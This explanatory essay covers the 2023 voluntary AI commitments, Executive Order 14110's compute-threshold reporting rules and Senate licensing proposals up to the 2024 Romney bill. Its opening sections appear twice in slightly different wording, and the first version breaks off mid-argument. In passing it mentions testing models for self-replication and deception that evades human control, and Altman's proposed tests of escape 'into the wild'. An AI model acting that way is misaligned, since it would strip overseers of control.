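# The 2025 US federal turn from AI risk regulation to deregulation

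## What did the federal government ask of AI developers before 2025?

In 2025 the United States government turned from managing the risks of artificial intelligence to removing rules that might slow its development. On January 20, the day he took office, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, his predecessor Joe Biden's main AI safety measure. Over the following months, Vice President JD Vance spoke against a safety-first agenda at a summit in Paris, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute, and the White House published an AI Action Plan that relied heavily on deregulation. In 2026, however, the same administration began to review and restrict new models before their release.

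These policies mostly concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. It is easy to assume that Biden had put their developers under a system of permits and that Trump tore it down. Biden had not. His administration first collected promises from the companies and then required them to file reports. No federal rule obliged a company to wait for approval before it trained a frontier model or released it at home. (An export rule of January 2025 would have required licences to send the weights of the largest closed models abroad, but companies did not yet have to comply with it when Biden left office.)

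### Licences, reports, agreements and promises

A licensing rule forbids an activity, such as training or releasing a model, until a government body has approved it. If the agency never answers, the developer may not go ahead. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, makes the same distinction when it describes a voluntary scheme of 2026 as stopping short of "formal licensing or requiring preclearance".

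A reporting requirement makes it illegal for a developer to withhold the required information from the government, but the developer doesn't have to wait for approval. It may continue its work as soon as it has reported, even if officials find the report alarming. They can act on what they learn only if another law gives them the power.

Under a testing agreement, a company lets government evaluators test a model, usually before its public release. The AI Safety Institute signed such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Companies choose whether to sign, and the evaluators cannot block a release based on what they find. A voluntary commitment is looser. It is a company's public promise about its own conduct, and it need not involve government testing.

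Only licensing lets the government decide whether a developer may train or release a model. Reporting is the requirement most often mistaken for licensing, because having to notify the government of a planned training run can look much like applying for a permit.

### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* gives the text, which contains eight commitments. The companies promised to red-team their major new models, which means attacking a system deliberately to find its flaws, using both their own staff and outside experts. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with biological,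 chemical or radiological weapons, aid cyberattacks, or copy itself. The companies also promised to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough computing power run it), share information about risks with each other and with governments, and reward outsiders who report weaknesses. They would develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what each new model can and cannot do. The last two commitments, to research societal risks and to use AI for problems such as cancer detection, were vaguer.

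The scope clause limited any commitment that mentioned particular models to those more powerful overall than anything then released. It listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 among the released models. The promises about testing therefore covered no product available on the day of the announcement. A company slightly behind its rivals could also have kept releasing models without the promises ever applying to them.

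Eight more companies joined in September. The version in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) closed that gap by covering any generative model more powerful than the signing company's current best one.

AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some of the voluntary commitments called for third-party oversight without settling who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action".

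### Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. It runs to dozens of pages and covers immigration, labor, civil rights and much else. The part that bound frontier developers, section 4.2, is only a few paragraphs long. In it, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" what he called potential dual-use foundation models.

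To meet the definition of that term, a model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; powerful automated hacking; and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if safeguards stop ordinary users from reaching such abilities.

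A definition built on danger is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, since nobody can measure its abilities before training. Section 4.2 therefore used compute thresholds, amounts of computation above which the rule applies. A company can estimate its computation in advance. Biden told Commerce to work out proper technical conditions in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and set interim figures to use until then:

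| What | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Most models | more than 10^26 operations used in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | more than 10^23 operations used in training |
| Computing clusters | machines in a single datacenter, linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training |

The first two figures are total operations and the third is operations per second, a difference that has confused people. For instance, the news article *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, in Stanford Emerging Technology Review, gives the model threshold as 10^26 operations per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or under twelve days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical peak, so they would take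 longer. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, apparently because of concerns about biological weapons, which the order discusses later.

Biden had aimed the duty at the next generation of models, and few companies, possibly none, exceeded the thresholds at first. The same article cites a congressional report that put 10^26 slightly above the computation used for GPT-4, though OpenAI had not disclosed the figure. In September 2024, Commerce proposed turning the interim arrangement into a permanent quarterly rule. In the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), it estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and said the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use".

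The obvious weakness of a compute threshold is that a model's size and its danger are different things. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said that a model need not pass a compute threshold to be potentially dangerous. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thought the requirement was proportionate, given what companies were spending and what their chief executives were predicting. These views are compatible, because a threshold is an easy way to decide which developers to ask but a poor way to decide which models are safe. How much its crudeness matters depends on what the government does with the answers. A threshold set too low creates some extra paperwork under a reporting requirement, but under licensing it would delay or block a model.

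### What Commerce could demand, and on what authority

Section 4.2 listed three kinds of information that a covered company had to supply "on an ongoing basis":

- any ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing or producing such models, including the physical and cybersecurity protections around the training process;
- who owns and possesses the model weights, and how the company protects them;
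- the results of red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, along with the measures the company has taken to meet safety objectives.

Until NIST had written its guidance, the company had to report the results of any red-teaming it "has conducted" on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. As worded, this interim duty did not require a company to run such tests. Anyone, whether a company or an individual, who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster over the threshold also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

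Biden drew his authority from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that presidents could steer private industry toward defense needs. Section 705 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) lets the President obtain information from any person, require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Since 2003, the text has expressly included studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. A person who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. If a company asks, the government must keep the information it obtains confidential, unless the President decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. Section 705 does not let anyone approve or forbid a product, so a licensing rule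 for frontier models would have needed another legal basis.

Commerce used the power on January 26, 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, told an audience at Stanford that companies would have to tell the government every time they trained a new large language model and share their safety results. She did not say what the government might do with the results, according to an article that Stanford republished.

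In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Ashley Mehra (2025) argued that this was not a proper use of the Defense Production Act. In Mehra's view, the Act exists to secure tangible goods in a crisis, and presidents had mostly used it that way, from minerals for the stockpile under Eisenhower to ventilators under Trump. Mehra saw little connection between production and a demand for test results about speculative future harms. In its 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department had reasoned that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cyber defenses were already building AI models into their products, so the government needed to know who could supply such models and whether the models were reliable and secure against tampering.

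The objection seems to me stronger against some items than others.

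## What did the federal government ask of AI developers before 2025?

In 2025 the US government turned from managing the risks of artificial intelligence to removing rules that might slow its development. On January 20, 2025, the day he took office, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, his predecessor Joe Biden's main AI safety measure. Over the following months, Vice President JD Vance spoke against a safety-first agenda at a summit in Paris, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute, and the White House published an AI Action Plan that relied heavily on deregulation. In 2026, however, the same administration began to review and restrict new models before their release.

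These policies mostly concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. It is easy to assume that Biden had put their developers under a system of permits and that Trump tore it down. Biden had not. His administration first collected promises from the companies and then required them to file reports. No federal rule obliged a company to wait for approval before it trained a frontier model or released it at home. (An export rule of January 2025 would have required licences to send the weights of the largest closed models abroad, but companies did not yet have to comply with it when Biden left office.)

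### Licences, reports, agreements and promises

A licensing rule forbids an activity, such as training or releasing a model, until a government body has approved it. If the agency never answers, the developer may not go ahead. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for Congress, makes the same distinction when it describes a 2026 White House scheme as stopping short of "formal licensing or requiring preclearance".

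A reporting requirement legally obliges a developer to give the government information, but not to wait for its approval. Once the developer has reported, it may continue its work immediately, even if officials find the report alarming. Officials can act on the information only if another law gives them the power to do so.

Under a testing agreement, a company lets government evaluators test a model, usually before its public release. The AI Safety Institute signed such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Companies enter these agreements by choice, and the evaluators cannot veto a release based on their findings. A voluntary commitment is a looser arrangement in which a company makes a public promise about its own conduct, and it need not involve government testing.

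Only licensing lets the government, rather than the developer, decide whether a model is trained or released. People most often mistake reporting for licensing, because having to notify the government of a planned training run can look much like applying for a permit.

### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 the White House announced commitments from seven companies. The privacy advocacy group EPIC lists them in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the text, which contains eight commitments. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts red-team major new models (deliberately attack them to find flaws). The tests were to cover help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, and whether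 a model could copy itself. The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough computing power run it), share information about risks with each other and with governments, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what each new model can and cannot do. The last two commitments, on research into societal risks and on using AI for problems such as cancer detection, were vaguer.

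Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, and the text named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as the models to exceed. The promises about testing therefore covered no product available on the day of the announcement. A company slightly behind its rivals could also have kept releasing models that the commitments never covered. Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) closed that gap by covering any generative model more powerful than the signing company's own best one.

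The voluntary commitments did not assign anyone to check whether companies kept them. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some called for third-party oversight without settling who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action".

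### Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed an order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It covers immigration, labor, civil rights and much else. Section 4.2, the part that bound frontier developers, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" what the order called potential dual-use foundation models.

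To meet the definition of that term, a model must have at least tens of billions of parameters, be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's examples were making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful automated hacking, and evading human control through deception. A model still meets the definition if it has safeguards that stop ordinary users from reaching such abilities.

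A definition built on danger is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, since nobody can measure its abilities before training. A company can, however, estimate its computation in advance, and section 4.2 relied on compute thresholds, amounts of computation above which the rule applies. Biden told Commerce to work out proper technical conditions in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and set interim figures to use until then:

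| What | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Most models | more than 10^26 operations used in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | more than 10^23 operations used in training |
| Computing clusters | machines in a single datacenter, linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training |

The figures for models are totals and the figure for clusters is a rate, which has confused people. *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, a news article in Stanford Emerging Technology Review, for instance, mistakenly gives the model threshold as 10^26 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or just under twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical peak, so they would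 take longer. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, apparently because of the concerns about AI and biological weapons that appear later in the order.

Biden aimed the reporting requirement at the next generation of models, and few companies, possibly none, exceeded its thresholds at first. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review article cites a congressional report that put the 10^26-operation threshold slightly above the computation used to train GPT-4, though OpenAI had not disclosed how much it used. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent quarterly reporting rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Commerce estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and said the model threshold was above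 "all or virtually all models in use".

The obvious weakness of such a threshold is that a model's size doesn't determine how dangerous it is. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objected in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review article that a model need not pass a compute threshold to be potentially dangerous. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thought the requirement proportionate, given what companies were spending and what their chief executives were predicting. They can both be right, because a threshold is an easy way to decide whom to ask but a poor way to decide which models are safe. How much its crudeness matters therefore depends on what the government does with the answers. If the threshold is too low, a reporting duty creates some extra paperwork, while a licensing rule would delay or block models.

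### What Commerce could demand, and on what authority

Section 4.2 listed the information that a covered company had to supply "on an ongoing basis":

- any ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing or producing such models, including the physical and cybersecurity protections around the training process;
- who owns and possesses the model weights, and how the company protects them;
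- the results of red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, along with the measures the company has taken to meet safety objectives.

Until NIST had written its guidance, the company had to report the results of any red-teaming it "has conducted" on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. As worded, the rule did not require the company to run such tests. Any individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster over the threshold also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

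Biden relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents steer private industry toward defense needs. Section 705 allows the President to obtain information from any person, require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Since 2003, the section has expressly covered studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. A person who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The government must keep the information confidential if the company asks, unless the President decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. Section 705 does not authorize anyone to approve or forbid a product, so a licensing rule for frontier models would have needed another legal basis.

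Commerce used the power quickly. On January 26, 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, told an audience at Stanford that companies would have to tell the government every time they trained a new large language model and share their safety results. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review article, she did not say what the government might do with those results.

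Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argued that demanding test results from AI developers was not a proper use of the Defense Production Act. On Mehra's reading, the Act exists to secure tangible goods for the national defense, and presidents had mostly used it that way, from minerals for the stockpile under Eisenhower to ventilators under Trump. Test results about speculative future harms, in Mehra's view, have little to do with production. The Commerce Department had argued in the Federal Register in 2024 that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cyber defenses were already building AI models into their products, so the government needed to know who could supply such models and whether they were reliable and secure against tampering.

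Mehra's objection is stronger against some reporting requirements than others. A survey of who is training large models, and on what hardware, looks very much like the industry study that Congress wrote into section 705. A continuing duty to report test results, such as those on a model's capacity to influence events, is harder to fit under that section. But Mehra also lists preventing bias and job losses among the purposes of the reporting duty, and those phrases come from the order's opening statement of aims. Section 4.2 gives a narrower purpose, the continuous availability of safe and reliable AI, including for the national defense.

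### A training run of 3 × 10^26 operations

Suppose that in the spring of 2024 an American company plans to start training a general-purpose language model that summer, using 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the interim threshold. The company would be unwise to assume that it has nothing to report yet because the threshold applies to any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Planned activities are on the list of things to report, and Commerce had sent its survey to companies that were only planning such models.

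The company tells Commerce about the planned training run and its protections against theft and sabotage. Section 4.2 sets no review period and no minimum gap between the report and the start of training, so the company does not have to wait for a reply.

A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need about 35 days at theoretical peak to perform 3 × 10^26 operations. If the chips deliver a third of their peak in practice, the run takes around 104 days. A company that wants to finish sooner in one datacenter needs a cluster over the threshold and must report its location and computing power too. Splitting the run between two smaller sites might keep each under the cluster threshold, but the company would still have to file the reports on the model.

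Once the model exists, the company reports who holds the weights, how it guards them, and the results of red-team tests. If the red team finds that the model gives a novice real help with a dangerous pathogen, the company must tell Commerce and describe any measures it has taken in response. Nothing in section 4.2 requires it to fix the problem or delay the launch. Managers who willfully hide the result, however, commit a crime. The $10,000 fine is trivial compared with the cost of the training run, but they could also face a year in prison.

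Under a licensing rule with the same threshold, the company would have filed its plan in the spring, and if the Commerce Department had not answered by the summer, the chips would have sat idle.

If training used 9 × 10^25 operations, the company would not have to report the model, however capable it was. But 3 × 10^23 operations would be enough to require a report if the model were trained mainly on protein sequences.

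### Work for the agencies

Most of the order's other safety provisions assigned work to government departments. NIST had 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to produce guidelines for safe development, including generative AI companions to its existing frameworks on AI risk and secure software. It also had to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and write the red-teaming guidance that the companies' reports would be based on. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review article, some people working with the agency said it lacked the money or expertise to do this adequately. The Department of Energy had to build tools to test whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical or critical-infrastructure threats.

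A few provisions went beyond guidance. Using emergency economic powers rather than the Defense Production Act, Biden told Commerce to propose rules that would require American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, and to cut off foreign resellers that did not pass on the same information. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require their grantees to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Officials were also to take steps toward making AI safety guidelines mandatory, in whole or part, for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

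Biden came closest to raising the question of licensing in two requests for advice in his executive order. He asked the Secretary of Homeland Security for a report on AI and weapons of mass destruction, with recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of risky models. He also asked the Commerce Department to consult the public and recommend policy on models whose weights anyone can download, since users can remove their safeguards. Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence about the extra risk from open weights to determine whether restrictions were justified. It recommended that the government build its ability to monitor such models and keep the option of restricting some future ones.

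## Had licensing already lost support in Washington before the 2024 election?

No committee or chamber of Congress voted on a licensing rule for frontier models before the 2024 election, though senators from both parties proposed such rules between May 2023 and December 2024. By the last proposal, the licence had become a veto that officials would have had 90 days to use.

A licensing law had almost no chance of passing in the Congress of 2023–2024, though weaker binding rules had more support. Any account of how a Democratic president might have used that support after 2024 is conjecture, but the events of that year limit what is plausible.

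### Altman asks for a licensing agency

On May 16, 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix 2023), a rush transcript of the hearing, he suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses what rules they would make if they were in charge for a day. Altman said he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Models would also have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as whether they could replicate themselves and escape "into the wild", and independent experts would audit compliance.

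This was full licensing, since a developer would have needed permission both to build and to release a covered model. But Altman defined the threshold by capability rather than computation, so the agency would have had to guess which training runs needed a licence.

He also told Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licences not for the models of the day but for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (loosely, AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking). OpenAI's own products would have needed no licence at first, and he said it might take a long time to build systems that did.

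Several senators liked the idea. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pointed out that nobody can just decide to build a nuclear power plant, and argued for an agency that could issue and revoke licences. The law firm Pillsbury listed him and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency at the hearing. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of AI companies, wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs, and the power to recall a product after release.

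Others had doubts. IBM's Christina Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. When Graham pressed her, she said she did not think a new agency was necessary, but conceded that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme for something as vast as AI. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might eagerly regulate it anyway.

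A senator commits to very little by praising a proposed agency at a hearing. Nobody there had to choose a licensing threshold or a budget, and Altman's proposal never went beyond testimony.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The subcommittee's chair, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, took up the idea in a short framework on September 8, 2023. Its first proposal was a "licensing regime administered by an independent oversight body". Companies would have had to register with that body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have had to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body would have had the authority to audit companies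 that sought licences.

Blumenthal and Hawley were in some ways more ambitious than Altman. They named a model already on the market, and by including facial recognition they covered companies far from the frontier. But their licence depended on how a company ran its safety work. The senators didn't specify whether a developer would need approval for each new model before training or release, how long a decision could take, or whether a company could operate while it waited.

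Blumenthal hoped to finish a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). He and Hawley did not introduce the licensing regime as a bill before that Congress ended in January 2025. But Hawley, a Republican, had publicly supported licensing models as capable as GPT-4 through the framework.

### Why a president needed a statute

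Biden signed Executive Order 14110 seven weeks later. It required frontier developers to submit reports but not to obtain licences, and Biden said that Congress still had to act. Even if he had wanted licensing, he could not have created a general scheme by executive order.

A president can tell federal agencies how to use their existing powers, but he needs authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress to forbid a private company from doing something lawful. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), after Harry Truman ordered the seizure of steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Court held that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power, even in wartime.

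In Graham's nuclear comparison, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can stop someone from running a reactor because Congress, in the Atomic Energy Act, made it illegal to run one without a licence. Another statute lets the Food and Drug Administration keep a new drug off the market. No comparable law made it illegal to train or release an AI model without permission, and the section of the Defense Production Act behind Biden's reporting requirement only lets officials gather information.

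Other laws came closer but did not cover ordinary domestic releases. Export control law lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending technology abroad, which is why Biden's only licensing rule for model weights, issued in January 2025, was an export rule. Emergency economic powers concern foreign threats and dealings with foreigners. A president can also refuse to buy models that have not passed a government test, but a company that loses a federal contract can still sell to everyone else.

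Recent Supreme Court decisions had made it harder for an administration to stretch one of these laws to cover licensing. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. A permit system for a whole industry, based on a power to send out questionnaires, would have been easy to challenge under either decision.

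Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) makes the same legal point about an order that Trump signed in June 2026. To impose mandatory licensing, an administration would have had to use an existing statute or get a new one from Congress, and the courts would quickly have stopped a scheme without plausible statutory backing. This reasoning applies equally to Biden and to any Democratic successor.

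Some senators had heard a similar warning at a hearing in September 2023. Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, testified there about national security risks from advanced AI. Four senators later wrote in a letter that the hearing included testimony that the government might lack the authority to respond adequately to extreme risks from general-purpose frontier models.

### A licence in April, a roadmap in May

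The four were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King, a Maine independent who sits with the Democrats. Their letter, published on April 16, 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024), contains the clearest licensing proposal of the period. It focuses on the extreme risk that AI could help with biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons, and leaves bias, jobs and elections to other laws.

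They borrowed the threshold of 10^26 training operations from Executive Order 14110. Their framework would have covered models above it that were broadly capable and general-purpose, or that their makers intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Developers would have had to notify an oversight body before training, build in safeguards, and protect the model against theft and leaks. Companies selling or renting out large amounts of computing power would have had to check who their customers were.

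As the last step, a developer would have had to "undergo evaluation and obtain a license from the oversight entity prior to release". The evaluators could have considered only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the listed risks. They could also have issued different kinds of licence, for example allowing anyone to download a low-risk model but limiting a riskier one to vetted customers. The kind of licence matters because a developer cannot take back model weights once others have copied them.

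So the senators would have required companies to get permission to release models, but not to train them. That was narrower than Altman's proposal, which also covered development. It was also much more definite than the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, because officials would have had to approve each covered model. The senators left Congress to choose whether an interagency committee, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency would do this. They described the letter, which wasn't yet a bill, as an attempt to start a dialogue.

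They had addressed it to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, and the three senators working with him on AI policy: Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich. In the fall of 2023 the group had held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" on subjects from elections to national security. More than 150 experts took part, according to *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024). After the first forum, Schumer reported that every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. But "a role" could mean anything from a drug-style approval process to better technical standards.

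The group published its roadmap on May 15, 2024, 29 days after the letter, and did not propose licensing. Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024), in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released*, concluded that the roadmap did not "propose or even contemplate" a comprehensive AI law. Its largest concrete request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation, a figure from an earlier national security commission. According to IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, the roadmap made few calls for explicit guardrails and recommended that committees look at how existing regulations could apply to AI.

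The working group did suggest some binding rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *All-In on AI* (2024) lists legislation against online child sexual abuse material and a possible ban on using AI for social scoring, or rating citizens on their behavior. On frontier models, the group asked committees to work out when evaluation before release should be mandatory. The group proposed no bill on this, and the election was less than six months away.

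The omission mattered because Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule, and a licensing bill he did not want to promote had little hope of floor time. The lobbying firm ML Strategies (2024) judged that comprehensive AI legislation remained unlikely in that Congress. Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, noted criticism of the roadmap's focus on innovation and its lack of detail. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, commended the roadmap, a year after his company told the Senate that it saw no need for a new agency.

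### The Romney bill replaces the licence with a veto

On December 19, 2024, six weeks after Trump won the election, Romney and his colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, with Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, as a fifth sponsor. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added radiological risks to the list from April.

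The approval procedure had changed considerably. The developer would have tested its own model with an evaluation designed by the Office, then submitted the results with a written notice. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, calls this a "take-home test". The head of the Office could then have chosen to start a review, with 90 days to finish it. If the review found risks that were not sufficiently mitigated, the Office could have prohibited deployment.

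The bill did not expressly forbid a company from releasing its model during the review. Its ban covered only models that the Office had already prohibited. The Commerce Secretary could have written rules on timing, perhaps including a waiting period, but the bill did not include one. The sponsors also advertised a "presumption of approval". Strictly speaking, the bill combined a duty to test and notify with a government veto, and did not require a licence.

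Consider the company from the previous section, with its training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. The proposals would have treated it quite differently:

| Proposal | Before training | Before release | If officials never replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | A licence, if its capabilities passed the threshold | Required tests and independent audits | The company would have had to wait |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September 2023 | Registration, and a licence tied to its safety programs | Its own testing program | Unspecified |
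| Romney group's framework, April 2024 | A notice | An evaluation and a licence | The company would have had to wait |
| Romney group's bill, December 2024 | Security and red-teaming standards, but no notice | An evaluation, a notice and possibly a review | The company could have released, unless later rules set a waiting period |

If the company's tests showed that the model gave a novice real help with a dangerous pathogen, Executive Order 14110 required only a report, while the December bill would have let the Office stop the release. Reviewers would have compared the model's help with what a person could do without any covered frontier model. That baseline would have included help from smaller models, so as those improved, a frontier model could have offered more help before officials counted it as an added risk.

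If the Office prohibited the model, the company could have asked for a second review and then appealed to the Commerce Secretary. If each of the three stages took 90 days and notice took five days after each of the two reviews, a company that lost every time would have spent 280 days, about nine months, on the process. The real wait might have been longer, because the first 90 days began only when the Office accepted the company's notice, and the sponsors set no deadline for acceptance. The penalties were much heavier than those behind Biden's reporting requirement. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison, and other violations could have cost a company up to $1 million a day.

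The bill died without advancing past introduction. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) records no later action, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the bill as defunct. The sponsors introduced it fifteen days before that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, the day Romney retired. They can't have expected it to pass in two weeks over Christmas. Romney said he hoped it would be a starting point for Congress and the incoming administration.

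### What Congress was willing to advance

On July 31, 2024, before it received the Romney bill, the Senate Commerce Committee voted to send the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act to the full Senate, as LegiScan's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) records. That bill would have given the AI Safety Institute a legal basis to develop voluntary standards, but no power to block a model.

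The committee approved a firmer bill on the same day. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican who became majority leader the following January, had written it with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Companies whose AI systems had the most critical uses, such as in infrastructure, would have had to assess risks and certify that they met federal standards. A senior Republican was backing binding regulation, but the bill relied on self-certification and targeted uses of AI rather than frontier models as such.

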